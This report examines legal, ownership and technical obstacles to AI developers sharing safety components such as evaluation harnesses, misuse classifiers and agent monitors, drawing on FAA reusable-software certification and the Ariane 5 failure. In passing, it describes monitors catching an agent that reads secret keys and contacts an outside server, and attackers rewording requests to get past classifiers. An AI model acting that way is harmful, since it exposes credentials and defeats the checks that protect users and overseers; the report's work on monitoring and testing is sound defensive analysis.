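# Liability and Ownership Barriers to Sharing Safety Components Between AI Developers

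## What a shared safety component is and who depends on it

A safety component is software that detects, prevents or measures dangerous behaviour by an AI system or misuse of it. Companies that develop large AI models write such software to test a model before release, screen users' requests, and monitor the model once it is in use. Rival developers need much the same components, because a request for help with a nerve agent reads the same whichever chatbot receives it. However, each developer still tends to rely on its own tools for most of this work.

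Copying a rival's tool costs almost nothing, but the developer borrowing it has to find out whether it still works in a different system, who pays if it fails, who owns it, and whether competitors may lawfully cooperate on it.

### Harnesses, classifiers and monitors

An evaluation harness tests a model in a controlled environment. The developer supplies a set of tasks, a connection to the model and a rule for marking answers, and gets back scores and a log of everything the model did. xAI's *Grok 4 Model Card* (2025) describes a typical use. xAI used Inspect, a harness written by the British government's AI Security Institute (AISI), to test its model on 40 hacking puzzles. The model had tools for running code and solved 43% of the puzzles without hints. A harness is separate from the product, and users never touch it. Different companies can also easily use the same harness. In AISI's documentation,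 one test script runs on models from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google with little more than a change of model name and access key.

A classifier is a model that labels an input or an output, for example as a request for help with a weapon. It usually runs on live traffic, checking inputs before they reach the main model or outputs before they reach the user. OpenAI's *Introducing gpt-oss-safeguard* (2025) describes two designs. In the traditional design, people label thousands of examples as safe or unsafe under a written policy. The classifier is trained on those examples but not given the policy itself, so changing the policy means retraining the classifier. The gpt-oss-safeguard models instead take both the policy and the text to judge as inputs, and return a verdict with the reasoning behind it. The developer then decides what to do, such as block the text, send it for human review or log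 it. OpenAI's own products combine the two designs. Small, fast classifiers pick out conversations that touch on biology or self-harm, and a slower reasoning model reviews them.

A classifier can miss a harmful query, which can lead to a third party being injured, or block a harmless one, which turns away a legitimate customer. Two companies may reasonably disagree about how to trade off these errors. Anthropic built a classifier for nuclear-weapons queries with the National Nuclear Security Administration (NNSA), part of the US Department of Energy. In tests, it caught 94.8% of harmful queries and raised no false alarms, according to Axios' *Anthropic, DOE team up to spot dangerous nuclear chats* (2025).

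A monitor watches a deployed AI system's actions or reasoning and raises alarms. The ride-hailing company Uber runs one called ADR over its staff's AI agents, which take actions with software tools as well as answering questions. The paper *ADR*, by Li, Hu and colleagues, describes a sensor on each employee's machine that collects the user's prompts, the agent's reasoning, the tools it called and the software available to it. A lightweight first pass flags suspicious sessions, and a second model investigates them by reading source code and checking company policy. If a user asks for a summary of a work ticket and the agent reads secret login keys and contacts an outside server, the mismatch is visible in the record. On the team's own benchmark of 302 tasks, 42 of them malicious, ADR caught 67% of the attacks without a false alarm. The sensor runs hourly, so most alarms come after the event,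 though Uber has added a separate layer that blocks leaked credentials immediately.

A classifier typically judges one message or conversation, while a monitor follows a chain of actions, any one of which may look harmless. The two overlap, since ADR's first pass is a kind of classifier.

### Developer A, Developer B and the other parties

Suppose Developer A builds a classifier to detect requests for help with biological weapons. A trains it on its own users' traffic and tunes it to screen requests to its own model. In A's tests, the classifier catches most dangerous requests and rarely blocks biology students. Developer B sells a competing model and needs the same protection. B can hire virologists and spend months building its own classifier, or it can adopt A's. If it does the latter, A is the supplier, whether it charges for the classifier or gives it away, and B is the adopter.

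Several other parties have a stake in B's choice. The maintainer repairs and updates the classifier after release. This may be A, a foundation or a few volunteers, and after a while there may be no maintainer. The deploying business builds a product on B's model, such as a research assistant for laboratories, and may not know that A's classifier is inside it. The injured third party has no contract with any of these companies and is harmed by someone using help that the classifier should have blocked. The insurer has agreed to cover the losses of one or more of these parties. If it covers ten adopters of the same classifier, a single flaw could lead to claims from all of them.

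Suppose a malicious user of the laboratory product words a request in a way that A's users never did. The classifier lets it through, B's model answers, and people fall ill. A wrote the classifier but never saw the request, B chose the classifier, and the deploying business neither wrote nor chose it. In *Mapping the AI Supply Chain*, Cen, Gailmard and colleagues (2026) treat the AI industry as a network in which upstream organisations provide inputs to downstream ones, and they observe that responsibility and liability fragment when many organisations jointly produce a system. Here, B is downstream of A and upstream of the business that uses its model.

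### Negligence, strict liability and licences

Someone who sues for negligence, meaning carelessness that causes harm, must generally show that the defendant owed them a duty to take reasonable care, fell short of what a reasonable firm would have done, and caused the injury as a result. The dispute is about the developers' conduct, such as whether B tested A's classifier with its own model before switching it on, or whether A knew of a weakness and kept quiet. If B did everything a careful developer would do and the classifier still missed the request, B should win. Adopting a well-regarded classifier might therefore count in B's favour, though it would count against B to adopt one without checking it.

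Under strict liability, an injured person must show that a product was defective and that the defect caused the harm, but need not show that anyone was careless. In the textbook case, a bottler is liable for a bottle that explodes in a customer's hand, even though it inspected the bottle as carefully as anyone could. Defectiveness is hard to judge for a classifier. No classifier catches everything, and a single miss does not make one defective, just as a seat belt is not defective merely because a passenger died wearing it. Depending on the test they use, courts ask whether the product was less safe than people are entitled to expect or whether a safer design was available. Whether software counts as a product under these rules depends on the jurisdiction.

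Copyright generally forbids copying somebody else's code, and a software licence lifts that ban on stated conditions. OpenAI released gpt-oss-safeguard under a common open-source licence, Apache 2.0, which lets anyone use, change and redistribute the software, including commercially, provided they keep the legal notices. OpenAI also attaches a usage policy. Apache 2.0 disclaims warranties and limits the liability of the people who wrote the software, so B would take A's classifier "as is". These terms can weaken B's claim against A, but they protect A much less against the injured third party, who never agreed to the licence. A licence of this kind also does not oblige A to fix anything.

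### Published, tried and relied upon

A supplier has published a component once outsiders can obtain and lawfully run it. Outsiders have tried it once they have run it on their own material to see how it performs. They rely on it when their releases or live service depend on its output, so that if the component fails, the release or service fails too. Announcements about sharing often fail to distinguish these stages, and the evidence for each stage differs a good deal between the three kinds of component.

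Sharing has gone furthest with harnesses. AISI published its harness, Inspect, in May 2024, and METR, a non-profit that evaluates frontier models, calls it "absolutely central" to its work. *Apollo is adopting Inspect* describes how Apollo Research, which tests models for deceptive behaviour, switched to it. Apollo had already run tens of thousands of samples on its own framework, but after trying Inspect for three months, it retired that framework and moved all new work over. It had worried about losing control of design decisions, a poorer fit with its needs, slower delivery of new features and weeks of migration, but it did not list liability as a drawback. The Inspect team, which often answered complex questions within hours, did much to persuade Apollo.

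AI developers share harnesses too, even with direct competitors. In October 2025 Anthropic published Petri, a harness in which one model acts out scenarios that might lead the model under test to misbehave and another model scores the transcripts. Anthropic has used Petri in the alignment assessment of every Claude model since Sonnet 4.5, and has since handed its development to a non-profit. AISI made Petri a major part of its tests for sabotage of AI research. In April 2026 xAI's *Grok 4.20 System Card* (2026) reported an alignment audit with an internal tool "built off of Petri 2.0". So xAI published safety results that depend partly on a rival's code, though it adapted that code and wrote its own starting scenarios. The Decoder reported at Petri's launch that Petri is itself based on Inspect.

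For classifiers, there is little evidence of use beyond trials. OpenAI published the two gpt-oss-safeguard models on 29 October 2025. On 8 December, 75 people tested them and other open safety models at a hackathon in San Francisco. *Open Collaboration in Action*, by Chang, Jernite and Shen, puts downloads at over 40,000 a month. In late August 2026, OpenAI's page for the larger model showed 5,595 downloads in the previous month. The two figures may not cover the same models, and downloads are weak evidence of use.

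Wikimedia, which runs Wikipedia, left a more detailed record. Its engineers wanted to filter abusive edits, and Wikimedia's *Explore gpt-oss-safeguard-20b* logs their work with the smaller model in early 2026. They measured its speed on their own hardware and replaced companion server software that crashed. They also noticed that OpenAI's multilingual tests had not covered classification against a supplied policy, so Wikimedia might have to run its own tests for each language. They then moved the model to an experimental service, but still had to validate it, load-test it and deploy it to production. The University of California, San Diego, may be slightly further along. UC San Diego's *Safety and security* lists the smaller model under a "production model ID" for developers on its platform and tells them to plan for invalid or missing verdicts, but does not indicate how many use it.

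Neither organisation is a Developer B. No leading AI developer appears to have said publicly that it relies on gpt-oss-safeguard in production, and even OpenAI's products use a separate internal tool, Safety Reasoner, whose approach the published models follow. xAI's Grok 4 card mentions filters for biological and chemical weapons without naming their maker. Anthropic's nuclear classifier was already running on Claude traffic in August 2025, but Anthropic promised to share its "approach" through the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body, as a blueprint for others to build similar safeguards with the NNSA. A developer who follows a blueprint still has to build and test a classifier. Shared classifiers seem to be scarce for the most dangerous requests, but not for all content. Chang and colleagues also cite an open detector of sexual images with 90.5 million downloads a month, which curiosity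 alone is unlikely to explain.

Published monitors are newer, and the only companies known to rely on them are the ones that made them. When Li and colleagues wrote their paper, ADR had run at Uber for over ten months and was processing more than 10,000 agent sessions a day. By August 2026 it was processing more than 200,000 a day, according to NVIDIA's *AI Leaders Propose SAFE Guidelines for Cybersecurity Transparency*. Uber's *ADR* code release includes the sensor, the detector and the benchmark under Apache 2.0, but omits the part that blocks unsafe actions and the engine that generates new attacks to harden the detector. The search company Perplexity released a comparable monitor, Numbat, at the end of July 2026, and SAPinsider reports that Perplexity runs it across its own machines. When McRee (2026), a security practitioner, tested Numbat by having a coding agent scan a network, the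 matching rule fired (*numbat*). Production users outside the two companies are hard to find, but both monitors were released too recently for this to show much about adoption.

Organisations can therefore rely on each other's components, and with harnesses they already commonly do. Legal, technical or commercial obstacles could stop Developer B from relying as heavily on A's classifier. The obstacle could be legal because a faulty harness produces a misleading score inside a laboratory, whereas a faulty classifier can let through a request that leads to a lawsuit. It could equally be technical, because a harness connects to any model in much the same way, while a classifier depends on the policy, languages and traffic around it, as Wikimedia's engineers found. Commercial motives are also plausible, since Uber and OpenAI both kept some of their tools in house. All three explanations roughly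 fit the existing pattern, so the pattern doesn't show which is correct, and the remedies differ. If B fears a lawsuit, a promise from A to cover its losses might be enough to change B's mind. If the problem is technical, B will have to repeat much of A's testing no matter who carries the risk.

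## How aviation certifies software that is reused across companies

Avionics companies had Developer B's problem long before AI developers did. Many aircraft need the same kind of operating system or radio software. Proving that such software is safe costs far more than copying it, so a company that adopts another's software would like to rely on the proof as well as the code. The Federal Aviation Administration (FAA), which certifies civil aircraft in the United States, has had a procedure for this since December 2004. *Reusable Software Components* (2004), the FAA's Advisory Circular 20-148, sets out which evidence can move with a component and which the next company must produce itself.

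The FAA wrote the circular around DO-178B, a 1992 industry standard for aircraft software. DO-178B is a list of objectives, such as showing that the finished code does what its requirements specify. The list gets longer and stricter as the consequences of failure get worse, from Level D, where a failure would be a minor problem, up to Level A, where it could bring down the aircraft. Companies meet the objectives with plans, designs, test results and quality records. Most of the money goes into this evidence, so borrowing the code without it would save fairly little. DDC-I's *Safety-Critical Software Integration and Reuse in Avionics* (2026), a summary from a company that sells an aircraft operating system, puts the cost of a typical Level A component at tens of millions of dollars and verification at 60–70% of development cost.

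Before the circular, a supplier could resubmit all its evidence and repeat the work for each new system, or trace the evidence back through an earlier approval and argue that it still held. There was no procedure for one company to pass accepted evidence to another. Frank McCormick, president of the consultancy Certification Services Inc., told the trade magazine Aviation Today in 2005 that the second user needed access to all the original data, which was typically proprietary. Nick Bloom of the avionics maker Rockwell Collins also said that moving approved software from one FAA office to another could require more than half the effort of the first certification, partly because each new office had to learn about the software from scratch.

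### From the plan to the acceptance letter

The procedure involves four parties. The supplier provides the component, and the integrator combines it with other software on the aircraft's computer. The applicant asks for approval of the aircraft or equipment, and the certification authority, normally the FAA, decides whether to grant it. The integrator and the applicant are both adopters, and may be the same company.

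The procedure is voluntary and applies only if all four parties agree that the component is meant for reuse. The supplier and the first applicant each record the agreement in their certification plans. The FAA considers this important because the first applicant will probably spend more than it would on software for its own use alone. If the parties can't agree, they certify the software in the traditional way, as part of one system.

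The supplier writes its plan as early as possible. The plan describes the component's intended use, interfaces, limitations and software level, and how it might fail. It also goes through every DO-178B objective that applies at that level, usually in a table. For each objective, the supplier states how much credit it seeks, what it assumes about the adopter's system, what evidence it has, and what work remains. Three rows for an operating system might look like this:

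| Objective | Credit | Assumption of use | Left to the adopter |
|---|---|---|---|
| Source code follows the coding standard | Full | The adopter leaves the source code unchanged | Nothing, once it has shown that the assumption holds |
| Executable code meets its detailed requirements | Partial | Same compiler and compiler settings | Rerun the supplied tests on its own computer |
| Requirements trace back to those of the whole system | None | None | All of the tracing |

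Full credit means the supplier's evidence completely satisfies the objective. If the adopter has to do anything more, the credit is only partial, even if the supplier has spelled out every step. The adopter loses the credit if it violates the assumption behind that credit, for example by switching compilers (the programs that turn source code into something a computer can run).

The supplier then hands over the evidence, including the requirements, design, source code and executable code, installation instructions, and the test cases, procedures and results, especially for tests that the adopter must repeat. The supplier must also list the known unresolved problems, analyse their possible effects on safety, and describe any behaviour of the component that could harm the adopter's system, such as delays in delivering data. An ordinary software licence requires no such disclosure, and Developer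 A might hesitate to give a competitor a list of its classifier's weaknesses.

The FAA considers a supplier's component only during a project to certify an actual aircraft or piece of equipment. It reviews the plans and evidence of everyone involved and issues an acceptance letter only after it has approved the product. If the equipment depends heavily on the aircraft around it, the FAA typically waits until it has approved the installation too. So at least one adopter has to make the component work in a real product before anyone else can rely on the letter.

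The letter lists the exact version accepted, the system it was first used in, the assumptions, the limitations and the known problems. It also summarises the extra work the first adopter did, including bench and aircraft tests, which gives the next adopter some idea of what it will need to do.

When a second company wants to use the component, that company's FAA office reads the letter, contacts the office that handled the first project, and checks the company's plans and the component's service record. The FAA does not need to review the component's evidence again if the component is unchanged, the new use stays within the letter's limits, and no concerns arise.

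### What the adopter still has to do

The FAA states in each letter that accepting a component in one project does not approve it for another. Every later adopter must examine the component's safety and performance in its own system, confirm that the supplier's assumptions are true there, and complete every objective for which the supplier earned partial credit or none. The applicant remains responsible for showing that the whole system complies, including the reused component.

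The FAA lists verification that a supplier typically cannot do and that falls to the adopter, such as measuring how long the software takes to run on the adopter's computer, how much memory it uses, and how it interacts with the other programs there. The adopter must also test how the component copes with unexpected inputs, and do any ground and flight testing. The supplier can't do these things in advance because the results depend on equipment and software it has never seen. The FAA also warns adopters that they may have to check the supplier's claims themselves.

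If anyone changes the component, the acceptance letter no longer covers it. The parties must work out what the change affects, redo the relevant verification and get the new version accepted as part of another project. The analysis goes beyond the lines of code that changed. The FAA's examples of changes that raise concern include a new development environment that alters the executable code, spare memory falling below 5%, and effects broad enough to require repeating more than half of one type of test-coverage analysis. Even a bug fix has to go through this process, so an adopter may prefer to live with a harmless bug.

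An adopter that changes the component without the supplier's help becomes responsible for meeting all the objectives for it. This seems fair to the supplier, which cannot vouch for code it didn't write, and discourages adopters from making private versions. Under the same rule, xAI would have to show that its adapted version of Anthropic's Petri harness works, since Anthropic's evidence would cover only the original.

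Several projects may also adopt a component at the same time, while the supplier is still developing it. They must then all use the same configuration to earn credit for reuse, and the supplier must write a plan for informing every user of problems and changes.

### Secrecy, support and withdrawal

The FAA lets a supplier protect its source code through escrow. The parties agree that the adopter can access some data, such as the source code and design description, under set conditions without receiving a copy. They must record this arrangement in their plans. The FAA must still be able to inspect all the data, whatever the companies have agreed about trade secrets. The adopter may also need access if its system or the component has to be modified.

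McCormick told Aviation Today that the second user sees the acceptance letter, a list of the objectives already satisfied and an explanation of the remaining work, while some of the proprietary data can stay with the supplier. This works because the FAA has already reviewed the evidence on behalf of later users. Without such a regulator, the second user would have to examine the proprietary data itself or take the supplier's word for what it shows.

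The circular also covers what happens after the sale. The supplier keeps a list of every company using the component and preserves the data needed to change it, so that aircraft remain safe to fly even if the supplier goes out of business. Adopters report problems that arise in service to the supplier and to the authority that issued the letter. A new adopter must investigate a component's service record before reusing it. The supplier and adopter sign a legal agreement covering matters such as continued support and data ownership.

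The FAA's strongest tool is the airworthiness directive, a binding order to correct an unsafe condition in an aircraft or its equipment. A directive against any one system containing the component may end the component's reusable status everywhere. The supplier, its users and the FAA must then determine how the directive affects the other projects. AI developers are not subject to an equivalent order, so defect reporting between them would need another basis.

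The circular has no rule on who compensates the victims if a reused component contributes to a crash, or on whether the adopter can recover its losses from the supplier. The companies have to agree on these questions between themselves, and the courts decide them for everyone else.

### The circular under DO-178C

DO-178C succeeded DO-178B in December 2011, but the FAA has not updated the 2004 circular to match. The FAA still lists the 2004 circular as active and includes it in *Software & Airborne Electronic Hardware*, an index of guidance last updated in May 2024. However, the FAA's main circular on DO-178C, *Airborne Software Development Assurance Using EUROCAE ED-12( ) and RTCA DO-178( )* (2017), omits the 2004 circular from a list of related guidance. Under the 2004 circular, the FAA decides whether the reuse procedure applies when an applicant proposes a standard other than DO-178B.

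The FAA has applied it. Lynx, a supplier formerly called LynuxWorks, lists a 2020 acceptance of its operating system LynxOS-178 under DO-178C at Level A. Under the 2017 circular, an applicant can also rely on the original approval of older software when putting it into a new system, provided that the software needs no modification, its level is high enough and its service record is acceptable.

The new standard did not remove the adopter's work either. Benjamin Brosgol of the software company AdaCore explains in *DO-178C meets the FACE Technical Standard* (Military Embedded Systems, 2020) that reuse under DO-178C begins with an analysis of everything the new setting might affect. A company that moves identical source code to a new processor must verify again that the program finishes in time and has enough working memory.

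### Which components won letters, and what they saved

The first letter, in January 2005, covered a module made by DVSI that digitises and compresses speech for aircraft radios. Three competitors, Rockwell Collins, Honeywell and Avidyne, had already put the module into prototype radios, according to Aviation Today. The FAA accepted it at Level C after certifying a Collins radio on a Delta Air Lines Boeing 737.

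The FAA granted LynxOS-178 Reusable Software Component (RSC) status in March 2006, according to LinuxDevices' *FAA grants RSC status to Linux-friendly RTOS* (2006). LynuxWorks, the supplier, depended heavily on Collins, the first adopter. Collins had modified an earlier LynuxWorks product, certified the result for a Bombardier business jet, licensed the changes back to LynuxWorks and let it use the certification documents. LynuxWorks still had to build its own development process to Level A standards, and reviewers compared its data with Collins's.

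Jeppesen, which sells navigation charts, received an FAA acceptance letter in 2009 for a toolkit that puts its charts into other companies' systems. Wood (2009), in *Jeppesen earns FAA acceptance for electronic charts integration toolkit*, relays the company's claim that this was only the second letter ever issued, but given the two earlier ones, it must have been at least the third. Lynx lists further letters for LynxOS-178 in 2011 and 2020, and in 2020 it was still describing the product as the only operating system with FAA acceptance. Only a handful of letters are known from 16 years, though the true total could be higher because the FAA sends them to the suppliers, who may not all publicise them.

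The companies that Aviation Today interviewed in 2005 gave plausible reasons for holding back. Marty Gasiorowski, Honeywell's certification manager for a cockpit system called Primus Epic, pointed out that the first applicant does extra work that may help a competitor. Honeywell had instead obtained approval for the entire system as a single package and reused that. BAE Systems found that using the procedure for parts of a helicopter's flight controls would cost more than the traditional approach. Leo Moran, its director of software engineering, didn't want to go first or second, but said that four or five very similar applications would have changed his mind. Gerry Vossler of Smiths Aerospace worried that a company that designs for reuse would lose bids to cheaper rivals because of its higher initial costs, unless the aircraft maker asked for reuse.

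Nobody in the article mentioned liability. That is only weak evidence that liability wasn't a barrier, because company managers rarely discuss lawsuits with the trade press, and aircraft makers may have settled the question in their contracts long ago. But cost and competition seem to have been enough to deter several companies, even with a regulator willing to vouch for the component.

The number of letters also understates how much evidence companies share, because a supplier can sell its evidence to adopters without obtaining a letter. By 2005, Green Hills Software had delivered certification packages for versions of its operating system 15 times using the traditional approach. Wind River's *Accelerating Safety Certification with Certifiable IP Blocks* describes a similar business today. The company sells components with complete evidence for the first three of four certification reviews,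 and the customer finishes the last. It also supplies planning material for customers who want a formal acceptance under the circular, which suggests that many customers do without one.

The published figures on savings come from suppliers. Lynx claims that its accepted operating system saves adopters six to nine months compared with an ordinary package of evidence. DDC-I estimates that reuse cuts the cost of recertification by 50–70% on derivative systems and shortens integration from 18–24 months to 6–9. Both companies have a commercial interest in these figures, and neither supports them with an adopter's accounts.

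Large savings are still plausible. Bob Morris of LynuxWorks told Aviation Today that one person can review about 20 lines of code a day at the level required. Lynx says LynxOS-178 has roughly 60,000 lines, so one person would need 3,000 working days, or about 13 years, to review it once. An adopter that can skip most of this review saves a lot of money, even if it has months of its own testing to do.

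A company that adopts an accepted component must still do some of the certification work itself. LynuxWorks (2012) quotes an estimate that at most 65% of an operating system's code is independent of the hardware and therefore a candidate for acceptance. Lynx calls its accepted component "hardware-agnostic", yet the acceptance applies only to the PowerPC family of processors. DVSI's module was tied to particular hardware, so moving it to other hardware required some requalification. DDC-I adds that an adopter who recompiles the source code must verify the new executable. Its solution is to reuse the executable itself and put the settings that differ between aircraft in a separate file, which leaves only integration testing.

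### Ariane 5

The best-known failure of reused software happened outside civil aviation. On 4 June 1996, the first Ariane 5, a European rocket, veered off course and broke up about 40 seconds into its flight sequence. An inquiry board chaired by the mathematician Jacques-Louis Lions traced the failure to software carried over from Ariane 4.

The software ran in the inertial reference system, which measures a rocket's position and movement. One routine aligned the system before launch. On Ariane 4, it kept running for about the first 40 seconds of flight so that the crew could restart the countdown quickly after a late hold. Ariane 5 did not need this, but the engineers left the routine unchanged because it had worked well on the older rocket.

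The routine converted a number related to the rocket's horizontal velocity into a format that could hold nothing above 32,767. To limit the load on the processor, the original engineers protected only some conversions against larger numbers. They left this one unprotected because Ariane 4 could not fly in a way that would produce so large a value. Ariane 5 built up horizontal velocity about five times faster, so the number overflowed and the unit shut down. The backup unit, running the same software, had failed in the same way a fraction of a second earlier. The main computer then read an error message as flight data and swung the engine nozzles as far as they would go, and the rocket broke apart.

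The software worked as designed and was safe on Ariane 4, but it relied on an assumption about the rocket's path that was not true of Ariane 5. The system's specification did not include Ariane 5's trajectory, and the main pre-flight simulations used a stand-in for the reference system. Under a procedure like the FAA's, the supplier should have listed the limit on horizontal velocity among its assumptions, and the adopter would have had to compare it with the new trajectory.

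That would have worked only if someone had written the assumption where the adopter would look. The board found that the reasons for leaving the conversion unprotected were effectively hidden from outside reviewers in a mass of documentation. Hidden assumptions like this may be why the FAA told Aviation Today that it did not intend to issue letters retroactively for older software based only on compliance with DO-178B. The magazine gives the example of a graphics library written for aircraft that never bank beyond 90 degrees. Its programmers would have had no reason to mention the limit until somebody wanted to use it in an aircraft that does.

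### The automotive version

Car makers have a similar arrangement, but no government body issues an acceptance letter. ISO 26262, the main international standard for the safety of vehicle electronics, describes a "safety element out of context", meaning a component that a supplier develops without a particular vehicle in mind. The supplier makes assumptions about the vehicle, including how dangerous a failure would be, and designs and tests the component to suit. The company that adopts it must check those assumptions against the real vehicle. If they don't match, someone has to change the component or the vehicle's design. Suppliers often pay a private assessor to certify the component, which need not have been through a real vehicle project first. An AI supplier could start this way now, but its first adopter would have less evidence to rely on than the second user of an accepted avionics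 component.

### Where the comparison with AI breaks down

In aviation, a regulator can read every company's evidence, and it applies much the same standard to each company it certifies. Europe has its own regulator, the European Union Aviation Safety Agency (EASA), and companies seek its approval under a separate text, *AMC 20-115D* (2017). The FAA, EASA and industry groups spent two years bringing the agencies' software guidance closer together, Aviation Today (2017) reported, but the FAA warns that international projects may need work beyond its reuse procedure. Developer B has no such agency to read Developer A's evidence, and no equivalent of DO-178 to measure it against. The two developers could copy several of the FAA's rules into a contract, such as the duty to check assumptions and the adopter's responsibility for its own modifications, but a third company would have no reason to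 trust an acceptance letter they wrote themselves.

Requirements are also more stable in aviation. LynxOS-178 follows public standards for how programs should communicate with an operating system, so two avionics companies can want exactly the same behaviour from it. The speech module and the chart toolkit also do much the same job in every aircraft. A and B, however, may disagree about which biology questions are too dangerous to answer. People trying to get past a classifier will also change their wording once they learn what it blocks, so its requirements will change in a way that an operating system's don't.

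The code itself also differs, mainly in how it can be checked. Engineers can trace each part of an operating system to a written requirement and test it against that requirement. They cannot do this with the millions or billions of learned numbers inside a classifier, so good results on A's traffic are only limited evidence about B's, and A could probably claim full credit for fewer objectives. The more usual distinction, that avionics software is deterministic and AI is not, is less important and a bit misleading. A classifier can be set up to give the same answer every time it sees the same text, and avionics software can be less predictable than it looks. DDC-I describes how programs on separate cores of one processor slow each other down by competing for memory, so a program's worst-case running time depends on what the other cores are running. Aviation has not solved the problem of certifying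 learned software either, and DDC-I advises confining machine learning to less critical parts of the aircraft's software until regulators have worked out how to certify it.

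## What must be tested again when a component moves to another model

Suppose Developer A handles ten million conversations a day, and 100 of them ask for help with a biological weapon. A's classifier catches 95% of these and wrongly flags 0.5% of the others, so each day it misses 5 harmful conversations and raises about 50,000 false alarms.

Developer B installs the same classifier. B also has ten million conversations a day, 100 of them harmful, but more of its customers are laboratories and more of its customers write in languages other than English. On B's traffic, the classifier catches 80% of harmful conversations and wrongly flags 1% of harmless ones, so each day it misses 20 harmful conversations and raises about 100,000 false alarms.

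Overall accuracy falls only from 99.5% at A to 99.0% at B. A classifier that never flagged anything would score higher than both, at 99.999%. B therefore needs to know the false positive and false negative rates separately for its own traffic.

B also can't match A's results by moving the threshold, the score above which the classifier flags a conversation. If B raises the threshold until false alarms fall to 0.5%, it will miss more than 20 harmful conversations. If B lowers it to catch 95% of harmful conversations, it will get more than 100,000 false alarms.

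### How many test cases B needs

The false alarm rate is easy to measure. B can run the classifier on 10,000 random conversations, nearly all of them harmless, and count the flags. If the true rate is 1%, B should see about 100 flags, which is enough to estimate the rate to within about 0.2 percentage points.

Misses are much harder to measure. Only one conversation in 100,000 is harmful, so B would have to read about 5.9 million to find 59 harmful ones. Reading only the flagged conversations doesn't help, because the missed ones aren't among them. B will probably have to pay experts to write realistic test cases, and few people are qualified to do this for biological weapons.

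If the classifier misses a share *p* of harmful requests, the chance that it catches all *n* test cases is (1 − *p*)ⁿ. To be 95% confident that the miss rate is below some limit, B needs enough cases that a classifier at the limit would have at most a 5% chance of a perfect score:

*n* ≥ ln(0.05) / ln(1 − *p*)

B needs 59 cases without a miss for a limit of 5%, and 299 for a limit of 1%. If the classifier misses one case, the numbers rise to 93 and 473.

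A classifier that performs as well for B as it does for A will usually fail this test. If its true miss rate is 5%, it has about a one in twenty chance of catching all 59. Even with a true miss rate of 1%, it gets a perfect score just 55% of the time. B needs far fewer cases to detect a bad classifier. If the classifier misses 20% of harmful requests, 14 cases give B a better than 95% chance of seeing at least one miss.

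The formula also assumes that the cases are independent and resemble the harmful requests B will get. Fifty-nine rewordings of one question give little more evidence than one case. A can share its own test cases, but they aren't fresh if A used them to tune the classifier. If B wants a 5% limit in each of five languages, it needs 295 cases, 59 per language.

### Users, languages and policies

OpenAI's gpt-oss-safeguard models are a good test of whether a classifier can work for other developers, because the adopter supplies its own policy. OpenAI's *Technical Report* (2025) describes an internal test in which the models received several policies at once and had to label each text correctly under all of them. The larger model succeeded on 46.3% of texts and the smaller on 43.6%. Accuracy on each policy can be much higher than these scores, since a classifier that is right 93% of the time on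 each of ten unrelated policies would get all ten right only 48% of the time. Even so, both models did worse than OpenAI's internal Safety Reasoner, which scored 52.2%.

The gap was smaller on public test sets. OpenAI reported F1 scores, which combine the share of harmful cases caught with the share of flags that are correct (100 is perfect). On OpenAI's 2022 moderation set, both published models scored 82.9 and Safety Reasoner scored 82.8. On ToxicChat, a set of real users' questions to an open-source chatbot, the published models scored 79.3 and 79.9, while Safety Reasoner scored 81.3.

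OpenAI states two limitations of its gpt-oss-safeguard models. A classifier trained on tens of thousands of good labelled examples can still outperform them, especially on complex risks. They also need a lot of time and computing power, so they are hard to run on everything. At some of its own launches, OpenAI has devoted as much as 16% of total computing power to safety reasoning.

For other languages, OpenAI reported only a general-knowledge exam, on which the larger model scored 85.3% in Spanish and 60.2% in Yoruba at the highest reasoning setting. Abdullahi, Mgonzo and colleagues (2026), in *UbuntuGuard*, then tested classification itself in ten African languages. They started from questions that health workers, lawyers, religious leaders and other experts in six African countries had written. GPT-5 turned these into policies, other models wrote dialogues that either followed or broke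 the policies, and Google Translate translated both. The F1 scores were:

| Model | All in English | Dialogue translated, policy in English | Both translated |
|---|---|---|---|
| gpt-oss-safeguard, smaller | 97.3 | 84.9 | 78.3 |
| gpt-oss-safeguard, larger | 95.1 | 81.5 | 52.0 |

Poor translation may explain some of the drop, because native speakers checked only 20 samples in each of four languages. Even so, an adopter who saw only the English scores would have been badly misled, and might have picked the larger model for its size. The results also suggest that leaving the policy in English is an easy precaution.

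Classifiers can do well across languages if their makers train them for it. *IndicGuard* (2026) reports an F1 of 89.1 on users' messages in English and an average of 87.9 in ten Indian languages. *HaloGuard 1.0* (2026) reports a score of 86.1 on both its makers' own multilingual test and an outside test of about 29,000 examples in 17 languages, though both tests consist of translations from English. B should therefore find out which languages A trained on before paying for any tests.

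A difference in harm policy may be harder to spot. Even classifiers that read a written policy sometimes apply what they learned in training instead. *LPG* (2026) describes an experiment in which researchers took texts that broke a particular rule and deleted that rule from the policy, so the correct verdict became "safe". DynaGuard-8B, a classifier built to follow custom policies, changed its verdict in only 36% of cases. Qwen3-4B, a smaller general-purpose model, did so in 64%, or 82% when it reasoned first. If B permits something that A forbids, B should test that difference specifically.

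An average score can also hide poor performance on parts of a single policy. *Poly-Guard* (2025) tested classifiers against the published rules of real platforms. On Instagram's rules, the average F1 was 71.5 for hate speech but 27.3 for misrepresenting one's identity. A classifier with a good overall score on biology could likewise do poorly in the area of biology that B's customers work in.

### New prompts and new formats

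Good results on public test sets may partly reflect familiarity with them. *Evaluating the Robustness of Large Language Model Safety Guardrails Against Adversarial Attacks* (2025) compared classifiers on 1,300 public prompts and 145 prompts written for the study. Qwen3Guard-8B's accuracy fell from 91% on the public prompts to 34% on the new ones, while Granite-Guardian-3.2-5B's fell by only 6.3 points. Overfitting to the public prompts, or having seen them in training, is a more likely explanation than the new prompts being harder, because greater difficulty alone would not explain why one classifier lost nine times as much as the other.

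The format of the text matters too. In *UniGuard* (Pham, Vu and colleagues, 2026), the smallest Qwen3Guard model scored 85.2 on one set of ordinary prompts but only 9.8 on records of AI agents using tools. Llama Guard 3, a widely used classifier from Meta, scored 7.3 on the same records. Pham and colleagues then retrained the small Qwen3Guard model on 1,000 safety cases, each written as a prompt, a reply, a conversation and an agent record. Its score on the agent records rose to 66.4, and its score on ordinary prompts barely fell. Modest retraining can therefore repair a large failure, but under a rule like the FAA's, an adopter that retrained the classifier could no longer rely on the supplier's evidence.

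If B wants to screen its model's replies as well as users' requests, the model's writing style becomes part of the input. *Safe Resemblance, Silent Propagation* (2026) describes a text-reading guardrail whose thresholds produced no alarms in calibration on 192 harmless replies from each of two models. On new tasks, it flagged 7.8% of one model's harmless replies and 35.9% of the other's. The new tasks differed in both the wording of the requests and the format of the source documents, so the cause isn't clear. Still, zero alarms in calibration is weak evidence that a guardrail will raise few false alarms on new tasks, and the false-alarm rate can differ greatly between two models on the same tasks.

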